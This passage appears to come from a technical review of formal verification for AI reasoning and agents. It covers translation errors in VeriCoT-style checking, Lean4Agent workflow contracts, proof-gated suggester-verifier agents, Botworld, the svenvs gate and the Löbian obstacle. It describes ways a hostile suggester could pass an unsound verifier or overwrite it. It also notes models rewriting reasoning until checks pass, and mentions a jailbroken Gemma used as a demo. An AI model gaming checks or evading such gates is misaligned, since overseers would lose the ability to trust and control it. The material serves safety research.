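Now suppose the document states that a child qualifies *only if* they are under 21 and live with a parent. The chain's conclusion no longer follows, because there may be other conditions, such as a limit on family income. Let L be "Charlie is under 21 and lives with a parent" and Q be "Charlie qualifies". For Charlie, the new rule is Q→L, but a careless translator might write L→Q.

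To test whether Q follows, the solver looks for a case in which the rule and L are true and Q is false.

| Translation of the rule | Is there such a case? | Verdict on "therefore Charlie qualifies" |
|---|---|---|
| Q→L (correct) | Yes: L is true and Q is false. | does not follow |
| L→Q (reversed) | No: L→Q would then be false. | **follows** |

The solver's answer is correct both times. With the arrow reversed, the step it approves is valid but belongs to a different argument. The step in the original chain infers Q from Q→L and L, which is the same invalid rule used to infer a fire from a ringing alarm.

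VeriCoT lists its premises in English so that people or a second language model can judge them. If the translator gets the rule right but the search for premises then supplies "anyone under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies", a reader can see that the document contains no such rule. The list doesn't help when the translator reverses the arrow, because the English version still has "only if" and doesn't show the mistake.

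Some translators are especially likely to make mistakes that turn invalid steps into valid ones. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) uses 12,784 steps from mathematical reasoning that people had marked as correct. A language model altered each step slightly to make it invalid. Eight translators then turned both versions into Lean statements, and a prover tried to prove or refute each statement. If the prover proves the translation of an invalid step, the translator must have changed the step's meaning, which the paper calls *silent correction*.

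One altered step started from 3ˣ = 5 and gave 51 instead of the correct 45. When the translator Kimina put this step into Lean, it declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the Lean statement was vacuously true and could be proved despite the error. When Kimina translated the correct version of the step, it correctly made x a real number.

All four translators built specially for Lean had high rates of silent correction. Goedel, the best of the four at translating valid steps, had the highest rate on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues think silent correction is a side effect of training translators to produce provable statements. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, had much lower rates. The test can also miss errors, because a translator that turned every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid one into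 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) combines several checks on translations because no single one is enough. In one, a model translates the Lean statement back into English without access to the comments in the code, which might catch the reversed arrow. Another looks for proofs that succeed only because the assumptions can never hold, which should catch Kimina's natural number. *SymDiag* (2026) produces two separate versions of each step and flags the step if they disagree, so that a bad translation doesn't count as bad reasoning.

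*Position* (2026), which defends the use of symbolic checkers, argues that a sound checker's guarantee still holds when a translator supplies its input. Its example is a system that solved 95% of miniF2F, a set of competition problems. But miniF2F's problems are already stated in Lean, so the system couldn't mistranslate them. When a model also translates the statement, the guarantee covers only the resulting formula. Feng and colleagues accept that VeriCoT can prove that the translated chain follows from the premises, but not that the original chain is correct.

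### How often a passing chain is wrong

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and US tax law (SARA). The last column is calculated from their other figures.

| Test | Chains that passed | Wrong answers among passing chains | Wrong answers among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 5.9% | 39% |
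| BioASQ | 25.3% | 15.7% | 20% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 13.0% | 21% |

A chain can pass only if every step translates, so at least 45%, 25% and 15% of the chains were translatable. The true shares are higher, because the most common failure was an ungrounded step rather than a failed translation. Specialised Lean translators also have trouble with translation. On the harder problems in FaithformBench, every translator tested except Goedel failed to produce a well-formed statement at least 10% of the time.

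Feng and colleagues call a pass a strong predictor of a correct answer, which is true of the logic puzzles. The tax result is less clear-cut. On the biomedical questions, 16% of passing chains were wrong, compared with 20% of the others, and this difference could easily be chance because fewer than 100 chains passed.

Many correct answers failed the check. On the tax questions, 80% of the answers were right, but only 13% were both right and backed by a passing chain. Some of the failed chains did contain errors. In one puzzle, the model reached the right answer but assumed along the way that the only animal to eat another was the mouse that ate the tiger. This was false, because a rabbit had also eaten a dog, but the answer didn't depend on it. In a tax case, a chain failed because the translator could not express the remark that "there might be jurisdictional implications".

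Most passing chains also relied on premises that a language model had supplied. In a version of the system that didn't look for missing premises, the pass rates were 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%.

When the model rewrote its reasoning to address the problems VeriCoT flagged, many more chains passed, but the answers hardly improved. On ProofWriter, the pass rate rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, while the share of correct answers fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. The share of wrong answers among passing chains rose from 5.9% to 9.9%. Rewriting a chain until it passes can therefore make a wrong answer look better supported.

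*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step while the model is still reasoning, and sends the model back to try again if the step scores too low. This raised GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy on eight tests from 71% to 78%. But reducing the share of failed steps did not always improve accuracy. When the small model Llama 3.1 8B judged whether one sentence follows from another, the share of steps that failed the check fell from 38% to 11%, but its accuracy went from 22.5% to 21.7%.

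### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Even a perfect translation of the text might miss how the model chose its answer. In Hu and colleagues' results, the model Qwen2.5-7B wrote no reasoning steps on one set of science questions and still got 88% of them right, so the text did not show how it reached those answers.

Written self-checks can be misleading too. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks to check their own work. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for good results, made them check more often but didn't reliably make the checks more accurate.

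One response is to study the model's computation directly. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, looked for signs of faulty reasoning inside a network and corrected some errors by adjusting individual internal features. Another is to have the model write its steps in formal notation, so that nobody has to translate them. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), the model names the rule and the earlier lines that justify each step. But it writes these steps after free-form thinking, which remains unchecked.

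This gap may not matter for a single answer. If a chain is valid and its premises are true, its conclusion is true however the model arrived at it. For instance, the programs that checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis did not need to examine the thinking that led Claude to it. The gap matters when someone wants to use a checked chain to predict how the model will reason next time.

### A workflow as a Lean theorem

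Long tasks take many calls to a model, and the plan that connects the calls can be faulty even if every call goes well. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models such plans in Lean. It calls the plan a *workflow* and the record of one run a *trajectory*. In its main example, an agent has to repair a software bug in five steps: explore the code, reproduce the bug, fix it, verify the fix and submit the result.

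Each step has an instruction in English, a list of the variables it reads and writes, and a contract. Like a Hoare triple, the contract has a precondition and a postcondition. Lean4Agent uses this information for three kinds of check:

- **Structure.** Every variable that a step reads must be an input to the workflow or the output of an earlier step, and the agent must be able to reach every exit.
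- **Contracts.** The postconditions of earlier steps must supply everything that the next precondition requires. In one faulty workflow, a step produced a list of "snippets" and the next one expected "passages" with page numbers. In another, later instructions referred to earlier results that the model could no longer see.
- **Trajectory.** After a run, Lean, ordinary programs and a language model acting as judge check whether each step did what its contract required.

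The first two kinds of check happen before the agent runs. A language model writes the contracts from the English instructions. Wang and colleagues reviewed 1,460 of its conditions by hand and found 36 mistakes, mostly conditions that were too loose. Correcting them did not change which workflows passed.

Lean proves that a checking function returns `true` when applied to a workflow and its contracts. The proof uses `native_decide`, the command behind the fake proof of Fermat's last theorem, so it relies on Lean's compiler as well as the kernel. A much larger concern is that the theorem does not cover the language model.

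### What Lean4Agent assumes about each call

To get from the contracts to the agent's behaviour, Wang and colleagues add an assumption called *LLMExec*. With the names shortened, it is

```
axiom LLMExec (step) (before) (h : step.pre before) :
  ∃ after, step.post before after
```

The assumption is that if a step's precondition holds, the step can end in a state where its postcondition holds. This is a weak assumption, because it would be true of a model that succeeded once in a thousand tries. If the contracts fit together, it follows at most that a successful run is possible. A conclusion about every run needs the stronger assumption that each call actually meets its contract.

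In another way, the axiom is too strong. It covers every definable step, including one whose precondition is always true and whose postcondition is False. For that step, the axiom gives a state in which False holds, which is a proof of False. This doesn't affect the theorem about the checking function, which the computer proves by running the function. But any proof that used the axiom to draw a conclusion about the agent would be worthless. The remedy is to assume LLMExec only for the steps of a particular workflow and to make it a condition of the theorem, as Kumar and colleagues did with their assumption about sets.

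The contracts can require very little. In the bug-fixing workflow, the step that verifies the fix must produce evidence, but the contract formally requires only that this evidence be non-empty text, so even "The tests failed" would satisfy it. In one run on the web framework Django, Lean accepted the evidence although two tests were still failing. The test results showed the failure, and the language-model judge, which could see those results, also identified it.

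### Better plans, unproved models

Checking the contracts was still useful. Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 workflows. For each of two kinds of task, they compared three workflows that passed the contract check with three that failed, using five other models to run them.

| Task | Solved with passing workflows | Solved with failing workflows |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hard software problems | 58.3% | 43.5% |
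| 100 questions about AI papers | 36.6% | 27.5% |

Each group had only three workflows, and the passing ones might have been better for unrelated reasons. A repair experiment by Wang and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They took a failing software workflow and changed only what the check had flagged, giving each step access to the earlier conversation. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 52% to 62%, and GLM-5's from 48% to 60%. When GPT-5.5 judged the six software workflows without Lean, it rated the failing ones higher on average.

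They also used the trajectory checks to revise workflows after failed runs, which raised the share of software problems solved from 56.9% to 64.4%. The higher figure isn't comparable with a first-attempt score, because the agent retried the same problems with the help of test results.

Even with workflows that had passed, the agents failed on about 42% of the software problems. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about how the steps fit together. It does show why a phrase like "verified agent" is confusing, since it could refer to any of three claims:

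| Claim | What would establish it | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| This run obeyed the rule. | A check of the run's record against the rule | Yes, if a program can test the rule and the record is accurate |
| Every run of this workflow obeys the rule, if each step meets its contract. | A proof that the contracts together imply the rule | Yes for rules that the contracts cover, but with no evidence that the steps will meet them |
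| The model reasons validly. | A proof that every inference it makes is valid | No |

The claim about a single run is the easiest of these to establish, because the run is over and its record can be inspected without assuming anything about the model. Some rules still need judgement, however. In Wang and colleagues' workflows, 158 of the 1,460 conditions were too vague for a program to test, and a language model's verdict on those can be believed without being known to be correct.

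The theorem is true however often the steps meet their contracts, but it guarantees the result only for runs in which all of them do. If each of the five steps in the bug-fixing workflow independently meets its contract 95% of the time, all five will do so in only about 77% of runs.

The evidence suggests that the models in these studies do not always reason validly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that certain channels in cell membranes let through molecules with a mass of up to 1,000 daltons, then concluded that they let through a class of drugs with heavier molecules. One such step is enough to show that a model is not a sound reasoner. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but even a long run of valid chains would not prove that a model always reasons validly.

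An agent can reason validly and still break a rule, because it could start from a false premise, like the cruise controller with the faulty sensor. If a rule has to hold on every run whatever the model writes, something outside the model has to enforce it. *LEANGUARD* (2026) does this by checking each command against a written policy before the agent can carry it out.

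## An agent that acts only when a proof has been checked

A stricter gate than LEANGUARD's would let an agent act only with a proof that the action won't make things worse. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes such an agent, and Ramana Kumar and Benja Fallenstein tried to build one from 2015 to 2017.

The agent has two parts. The *suggester* is a sophisticated program that nobody has to trust. It proposes an action, along with a proof that the action is no worse than a default. The *verifier* is a simple, trusted program that checks the proof. Lightly reworded, the procedure from Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, is:

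```
agent(observation, default):
  (action, proof) = suggester(observation, default)
  if verify(observation, default, action, proof)
  then do action
  else do default
```

Let U(x) be the score the agent can expect if it does x after its latest observation. An action is "no worse" than the default if U(action) ≥ U(default), and the proof must end with that statement.

Suppose a robot in a simple game holds items worth 3 points, and an item worth 5 lies in the next square. By default, the robot stays put.

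| What the suggester returns | Verifier's decision | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| "Fetch the item", with a correct proof that this scores at least as much as staying | accept | fetches the item |
| "Fetch the item", with a mistake in the proof | reject | stays put |
| "Take yourself apart", with a correct proof that 2 + 2 = 4 | reject, because it is the wrong theorem | stays put |
| An error message | reject | stays put |

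In the second row the robot misses out on 5 points, although fetching the item was a good idea.

### The one-step guarantee

Whatever the agent does, its expected score is at least U(default). There are two cases.

- **The verifier rejects the proposal.** The agent does the default, so its expected score is exactly U(default).
- **The verifier accepts it.** The agent does the proposed action, and the verifier has accepted a proof that U(action) ≥ U(default). If the verifier is sound and the proof's premises are true, this inequality is true.

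Both cases hold whether the suggester is brilliant, random or hostile, but the second requires the verifier to be sound. If the verifier contained the bad rule about the ringing alarm, a suggester that kept trying until something passed could "prove" the inequality for any action.

The argument also assumes that the suggester can do nothing except return an answer. If it could overwrite the verifier or send commands to the motors, it could make the agent act without a proof. The suggester must also stop in time. If it ran forever, the agent would never reach the last line or take even the default action.

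The guarantee applies to the expected score. If the default scores 5 for certain and a gamble scores 0 or 11 with equal probability, the gamble passes because its expected score is 5.5, even though it does worse than the default half the time. Someone who wants to rule out such gambles has to define the score so that it penalizes them.

### Proof-carrying code

The idea of demanding a proof from an untrusted source predates this design. In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula described *proof-carrying code*, a way for a computer to run a stranger's program safely. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may read only certain parts of memory. The stranger sends a program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The computer determines from the program's instructions what must be proved, checks the proof once, and can then run the program at full speed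 without monitoring its memory accesses.

The stranger does the hard work of finding the proof, and the owner needs only a small checker. If an attacker alters the program on the way, either the proof is no longer valid for it and the computer rejects the program, or the proof is still valid and the altered program also obeys the policy.

For each decision, Kumar and Fallenstein's agent needs a new proof about what will happen in the world. This is much harder than proving which parts of memory a program reads, because it requires a mathematical description of the world. They used a world simple enough to describe mathematically.

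### Botworld

Fallenstein and Nate Soares created Botworld in 2014 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. MIRI described it as a toy environment for studying self-modifying agents. It is a grid of squares and walls, and each square can hold any number of robots and items. Robots can move around, pick things up and carry shields against attack. Some items are robot parts, so a robot can build other robots or take them apart. It can also inspect another robot and read its program.

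At each time step, the game reads every robot's command, resolves conflicts between them and updates the squares. Each robot's processor then runs for a limited time to choose the next command. A player's score depends on the items held by the robots in the player's home square at the end.

In most mathematical models of agents, the agent sits outside its environment and affects it only through its actions. In Botworld the agent's program is part of the environment, so an outcome can depend on the program itself. Suppose a robot gives a valuable item only to robots whose program is "do nothing, ever". An agent that calculates that doing nothing is best, and then does nothing, won't get the item, because it is running a different program. To get it, the agent would have to replace its program. Kumar and Fallenstein's design allows this, since each proposal consists of a command and the program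 the agent will run next.

They described Botworld in the logic of HOL4, the proof assistant behind Candle, as a function that takes the state of the whole grid and returns the next state. The robots' programs are written in CakeML. To compare two choices, they used a state with a hole in it, a description of the world that leaves the agent's choice blank. The theorem that the verifier looks for, as Kumar and Fallenstein write it, is

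u(h(π, a)) ≥ u(h(default)).

Here h is the state with the hole, π is the proposed program and a is the proposed command. The left side is the utility function u applied to the state with the proposal in the hole, and the right side is u applied to the state with the default in the hole.

"Safe" had no fixed meaning. One example was making sure that a particular robot is not destroyed. The agent could also "ratchet up" a minimum score, so that each improvement raises the minimum for later choices. Kumar thought the choice of definition hardly mattered for the technical problem. He said in an interview for *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019) that much of the difficulty lies in building an agent that reliably does *something*, whatever it is, and keeps doing it as the agent becomes more capable.

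### How far the project got

The project had a grant of $36,750, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*. The original aim was a Botworld agent that could turn itself into a provably safe agent of the same design. The aim later became to find out how far theorem-proving technology was from making this possible, and to improve it. In January 2017 Kumar and Fallenstein reported this progress:

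| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| CakeML, the language for the robots' programs | available, with a verified compiler |
| Candle, the verified theorem prover | in progress |
| Description of Botworld in HOL | done |
| Design of the suggester-verifier program | done |
| Proof that the program is correct | partial |
| Library for reasoning about successors | in progress |

So the one-step guarantee had a short proof on paper, but only a partial machine-checked proof for the program. One obstacle was running the suggester. The verifier should be able to receive a suggester as data and run it, but CakeML had no verified way to do that yet, so Kumar and Fallenstein pasted the suggester's code into the agent's program. CakeML has since gained this ability, and Candle relies on it.

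The size of the proofs was a bigger obstacle. The agent runs in a Botworld defined in HOL4, but it has to prove theorems about Botworld in its own logic, the one that Candle uses. So that logic needs a second copy of Botworld's rules, along with the scoring function and the machinery for reasoning about successors. Proving in HOL4 that the agent is safe then requires showing that the agent's copy means the same as the original.

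Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) had written a library for HOL4 to make that connection. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the method, which is to build a model of HOL inside HOL and show that terms in the model can have the same meaning as the corresponding terms outside it. But the library's running time grew faster than the number of definitions, and Botworld needed many definitions. If the time grew with the square of that number, for example, ten times as many definitions would take a hundred times as long.

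Kumar and Fallenstein began a second library that treats definitions as axioms wherever possible. This saves work, but HOL's safeguards for definitions don't extend to axioms, so an error in copying a definition could make the agent's logic inconsistent.

Kumar estimated in 2017 that finishing the agent would take another four person-years, on top of more than 25 already spent on the tools it needed. They did not finish it. In 2019 Kumar, by then at DeepMind, told Creighton that the proof had been a massive undertaking. The project had produced much of the necessary infrastructure and a better idea of what a prototype would take.

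### A similar gate in 2026

A later project, emberian's public code repository *svenvs* (2026), uses the finished Candle for a gate of the same kind. The verified gate surrounds an untrusted "inhabitant" and lets an action through only with a proof, which the inhabitant can't forge. As in the one-step guarantee, the proofs assume nothing about the inhabitant.

The core of svenvs is a set of theorems in HOL4. After each change to the repository, an automatic check proves them again from a clean copy and confirms that none uses `cheat`, HOL4's counterpart to Lean's `sorry`. The check doesn't cover the parts that depend on CakeML and Candle, and users have to rebuild those parts on their own machines. In one demonstration, the gate controls a program that balances a pole on a cart. In another, it checks each action of a small language model, a jailbroken version of Google's Gemma with its usual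 restraints removed.

The repository's description calls it a "self-verifying, self-improving Place for an AI to live within", which suggests more than the theorems establish. emberian is frank about this and writes that only the gate is proved sound, under named assumptions. One of the demonstration systems is there mainly to show that the safety theorem isn't vacuous. The claim that the system can safely improve its own proof checker needs dividing up too:

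| Change to the proof checker | Status |
|---|---|
| Add a proven shortcut to the tools around the kernel | proved and run |
| Replace the running kernel with another sound one | proved, but not run |
| Move to a logically stronger kernel | depends on an assumption that is still open |

The last row involves the same kind of self-trust that Kumar and Fallenstein were studying. According to emberian, the gap is due to a shortage of computing power and memory for part of their reflection library, which suggests slow tools are still a problem nine years later. Svenvs is a working gate built with tools from the earlier project, but it doesn't complete the Botworld agent.

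### The model of the world

Botworld's laws are defined by its rules in HOL, so a theorem about those rules can't be wrong about how robots behave there. No formal rules define a real warehouse in this way. Every proof a warehouse robot checks is about U, which includes somebody's model of shelves, batteries and people, so a valid proof can still be wrong about the warehouse if that model is inaccurate.

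Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about physical surroundings, but defend it as a natural one for reasoning about computer code, including the code of an agent's future versions, where a designer may want very high confidence. They also allow for uncertainty, since U can be an average over many possible environments.

Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, analyzes an agent that wants to install a new program. In Botworld, an agent that knows the rules well enough can prove that the installation will work. In a real computer, a cosmic ray might corrupt it. Suppose the default action is worth 10 points, and the new program is worth at least 12 if the installation works and nothing if it fails. With a 1% chance of failure, installing it is worth at least 11.88 points, so the agent can prove that it should go ahead. With a 20% chance,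 the guaranteed minimum is 9.6 points, which is less than the default, so this proof fails.

But the 1% is a premise, and the suggester can't be trusted to supply it, because it could prove almost any action harmless by assuming a convenient world. The model of the world therefore has to be part of the trusted base. The verifier may be a few hundred lines long, but the model it relies on would be enormous for a warehouse robot. This is probably the most serious limitation of the design. Kumar comes close to conceding it in the slides, which describe proofs for AI as premature because nobody has clear specifications yet.

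The slides also suggest a way to reduce what has to be proved. The seL4 kernel's security rests partly on an argument about the system's architecture, which reduces the question of security to whether the code meets its specification. A designer could similarly isolate a robot's motors from everything except one small program, and then prove only that this program never drives the robot above a speed limit. That proof requires a model of the program and the motors, but not of the people in the warehouse. The guarantee is also weaker, because a slow robot can still hurt someone.

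### Good actions without proofs

Some actions are safe and useful even though nobody can prove it. Soares notes that only some of the safe programs an agent might install are provably safe. An agent that acts only when a proof has been checked will reject the others.

This makes the agent less useful but not less safe, and the loss may be smaller than it sounds. No general method can decide for every program whether it is safe, but the suggester can choose among programs that someone wrote with a proof in mind. It also doesn't have to show that its proposal is the best one available. For example, showing that one route is no longer than another only requires adding up the length of each, whereas finding the shortest route can take a very long search.

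In 2017 it was also unclear where a suggester would get its proofs. Language models can now write many proofs about small programs, and they suit this design because it doesn't require anyone to trust them. They could still be too slow for an agent such as a car, which can't spend a minute looking for a proof that it should brake.

Kumar and Fallenstein suggested extending the design to reasoning that falls short of proof, such as *logical induction*, which assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The agent could then act on strong evidence, but the guarantee would weaken as it took more actions. If each accepted action independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being worse than the default, the chance of at least one such mistake in 1,000 actions would be about 63%.

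### Choosing the default

A proof that an action is no worse than the default guarantees little if the default is terrible. If a car is heading for a wall and its default is to hold its course, the verifier can correctly accept any action that ends in an equally bad crash. Fallenstein and Soares propose "do nothing" as a starting point, since it is at least unlikely to destroy the world. That works for an agent whose inaction is harmless, such as a program that answers questions, but for two aircraft on a collision course, doing nothing is the worst choice.

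A good default doesn't help if the score leaves out something that matters. Suppose the score counts only items, and a robot can gain 5 points by breaking down its neighbour for parts. A proposal to do this would pass with a correct proof. If the neighbour matters, the score has to include it, for example by giving zero to every outcome in which the neighbour is destroyed. The score also has to cover a long enough period. A delivery robot whose score covers only the next ten seconds could prove that stopping on a railway line is no worse than stopping beside it, but its default of standing still would no longer be safe once a train was coming.

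Svenvs deals with this last problem by requiring every action to leave the operator able to bring the system back to a state called "home". In a world with finitely many states, a computer can work out which states qualify. It starts with a list of the home states, adds every state from which the operator can reach one already on the list, and repeats this until nothing new appears. The gate then blocks any action that could lead to a state outside the list. The inhabitant may rewrite its own recovery mechanism, provided the rewrite doesn't weaken it. People still have to define "home" correctly, and the method works only as well as the model of the world.

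A better default gives a stronger guarantee but is harder to beat. A suggester can often prove that an action is no worse than doing nothing, but if the default is a competent program, the proof has to account for everything that program would have achieved.

The extreme case is the *Gödel machine*, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is useful. In Fallenstein and Soares's terms, it is a suggester-verifier agent whose default action is to remain a suggester-verifier agent. To justify any change, its suggester must prove that the unchanged machine would not later find something better. Because the unchanged machine would also act on proofs, the suggester must establish whether those proofs can be trusted.

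## An agent that must trust its successor

Suppose a software agent controls a dam's floodgates and may move them only after checking a proof that the move is safe. Its owners buy a faster machine, on which the agent could install a successor that follows the same rule. Installing a successor is also an action, so the agent needs a proof that the installation is safe.

Call the logic that both of them use T, and write □φ for "T proves φ". The natural argument has three lines:

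1. For every action a, if the successor does a, then □safe(a).
2. For every action a, if □safe(a), then safe(a).
3. Therefore, for every action a, if the successor does a, then safe(a).

The agent can prove line 1 by reading the successor's program, which moves a gate only after accepting a proof in T. Line 2 is a *reflection principle*, a statement of the form "if φ is provable, then φ is true". The agent's designers would accept it, since they probably wouldn't have chosen T if they thought it proved falsehoods. Fallenstein and Soares want the agent to be able to justify its successor by the same argument that convinced the designers. But the agent would have to prove line 2 in T, which is impossible if T is useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 as the *Löbian obstacle*.

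The agent could avoid line 2 by predicting everything the successor will do and proving each action safe, but then it would have no use for a successor. The designers of the chess computer Deep Blue likewise couldn't predict its moves. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* explains that they knew how it searched and could conclude from this that it would try to win. Reasoning about an agent without predicting its exact choices is called *Vingean reflection*, after the writer Vernor Vinge. In the argument above, the successor's actions appear only as "every action a". An agent that can approve successors like itself in this way is said to *tile*, as one floor tile follows another.

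### Löb's theorem

The logician Leon Henkin had asked what one could say about a sentence that asserts its own provability. Martin Löb's answer, published in 1955, was a more general theorem:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

It holds for any logic that contains basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check, because such a logic meets three conditions:

- **Condition 1.** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. Checking a proof is a calculation, and T can carry it out.
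- **Condition 2.** T proves □(φ→χ) → (□φ→□χ). Given proofs of φ→χ and φ, one more line gives a proof of χ.
- **Condition 3.** T proves □φ → □□φ. This is condition 1, proved inside T.

The proof needs a sentence ψ that amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences provides one, so T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). If T also proves □φ → φ, it can prove each of the following lines. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) gives a similar derivation.

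| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □φ → φ | the supposition |
| 2 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | what ψ means |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | line 2, condition 1 |
| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | line 3, condition 2 |
| 5 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | line 4, condition 2 |
| 6 | □ψ → □□ψ | condition 3 |
| 7 | □ψ → □φ | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □ψ → φ | lines 7 and 1 |
| 9 | ψ | line 8, what ψ means |
| 10 | □ψ | line 9, condition 1 |
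| 11 | φ | lines 8 and 10 |

Nothing in the derivation depends on what φ is. If T proves "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it also proves 0 = 1. A logic that proves □φ → φ for every sentence therefore proves every sentence. (Taking φ to be a contradiction gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.)

In the dam example, let a be opening every gate at once and flooding the town below. If T proved line 2 of the agent's argument, it would prove "if □safe(a), then safe(a)" for this action too. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that flooding the town is safe. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that compares actions with a default. They point out that if T proves that every action provably no worse than the default is no worse, then T proves that *no* action is worse than the default.

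If T is sound, every proof the agent finds still has a true conclusion, and the agent can act on each one without being misled. But the agent can't prove in T that T is sound. It can therefore be right to rely on its reasoning without being able to know that the reasoning is sound. Someone who accepts stronger assumptions can know this, as Candle's developers did for HOL by assuming facts about sets.

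Ahrenbach applies the same derivation to the standard logics of knowledge and belief. The usual logic of knowledge, called S5, has the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. If □ is read as "the agent knows", S5 also meets the three conditions, so an agent that can form sentences like ψ knows everything, including contradictions. The usual logic of belief fails in a similar way, because it assumes that an agent's beliefs are consistent. Ahrenbach proposes two weaker logics that avoid these failures.

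An agent that knew less about itself might avoid this problem. *Self-referential theories* (2020) restates a known result that a truthful machine capable of arithmetic and self-reflection can't know both that it is truthful and what its own code is. The dam's agent can't avoid the problem this way, because it needs to read its successor's code to prove line 1.

### Descending trust

Löb's theorem doesn't stop a logic from proving a reflection principle for a *weaker* logic. Let T₀ be ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. Build T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and T₃ from T₂. An agent that starts with T₃ can have three successors:

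| Agent | Acts on proofs in | Can prove a successor safe if it uses |
|---|---|---|
| original | T₃ | T₂ |
| first successor | T₂ | T₁ |
| second successor | T₁ | T₀ |
| third successor | T₀ | none of these theories |

The original agent doesn't have to consider the second successor separately. Building the second successor is one of the first successor's actions, so the first successor needs a proof in T₂ that building it is safe, and the original can prove that such proofs have true conclusions. The chain ends with the third successor, which can't justify a fourth by this argument.

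In Fallenstein and Soares's example, the agent starts with T₇ and can rewrite itself seven times. A higher starting number allows more rewrites, but still only finitely many. Even an agent whose theory had reflection principles for all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on would have to pick one of them for its successor. It might pick T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, but from then on the number would fall by at least one with each successor.

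Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor. For example, T₁ proves that T₀ is consistent, which T₀ can't do. This is an odd result for a self-improving agent, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted to avoid it. *Strongly-normalising agents* (Bak, 2015) quotes their list of requirements, which begins with an endless series of agents "whose level of trusted mathematics never drops below T".

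Reversing the sequence, so that T₀ has a reflection principle for T₁, T₁ has one for T₂, and so on forever, makes T₀ inconsistent if the theories differ only in their numbering. In that case, raising every number in a T₀ proof by one gives a T₁ proof. T₀ can prove this, so whenever it proves that a sentence is provable in T₀, it can also prove the sentence itself. T₀ then has a reflection principle for itself, which makes it inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

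Fallenstein and Soares describe a more careful sequence of theories that prove only true statements. In these theories the reflection principle covers only statements of the form "at every time t, some property holds", where a computer can test the property at any given time. "Up to time t, the AI has not destroyed the world" can qualify if the world follows computable rules. An agent can use these theories to justify an unlimited series of rewrites, but it has to keep rewriting itself because no theory in the sequence has a reflection principle for itself.

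### The procrastination paradox

The restriction to "at every time" excludes goals that the agent must reach at *some* time. A careless reflection principle for such goals leads to the *procrastination paradox*.

Suppose an agent's only goal is to get a button pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves its program unchanged. Pressing is the default, so the agent waits only if it has a proof that waiting is no worse. Now suppose that its designers have simply given it the reflection principle as an axiom. It can then argue as follows:

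1. If the agent waits now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that waiting is no worse than pressing.
2. If it presses the button, it reaches the goal. If it has a proof, the conclusion is true by the axiom, so it will still reach the goal later.
3. Waiting now is therefore no worse than pressing now.

The agent waits. At the next step it is in exactly the same situation and waits again, so it never presses the button.

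An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't carry out the second step. It can't prove that waiting is acceptable, so it falls back on the default and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way set theory solves the procrastination paradox. A repair that gives the agent more trust in its successors has to avoid bringing the paradox back. One of the 2013 constructions, an endless series of theories known as Marcello's waterfall, didn't avoid it, according to a summary of a MIRI workshop, *Vingean Reflection*.

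Giving later steps less weight can help. Fallenstein and Soares adapt their careful sequence to agents that add up a score over time in this way. A computer can then calculate a bound on how much all the steps after time t could still add to the score. This lets the agent rewrite "this action scores at least as much as the default" as a statement about every time t, which the reflection principle covers.

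### A reflection principle in HOL4

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Kumar built a reflection principle in the proof assistant HOL4. They distinguish *outer HOL*, the logic in which HOL4 proves its theorems, from *inner HOL*, a mathematical description of that logic written in outer HOL. In outer HOL, `Suc x` is the number after x. Its counterpart in inner HOL is a piece of data that represents a constant named "Suc" applied to a variable named "x".

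The argument has two legs:

- **Soundness.** If inner HOL proves a formula, the formula is true in every model of inner HOL. Kumar and his colleagues had already proved this.
- **Correspondence.** In one specially built model, the inner copy of φ is true exactly when φ itself is true.

So if inner HOL proves the copy of φ, the copy is true in the special model, and φ is true.

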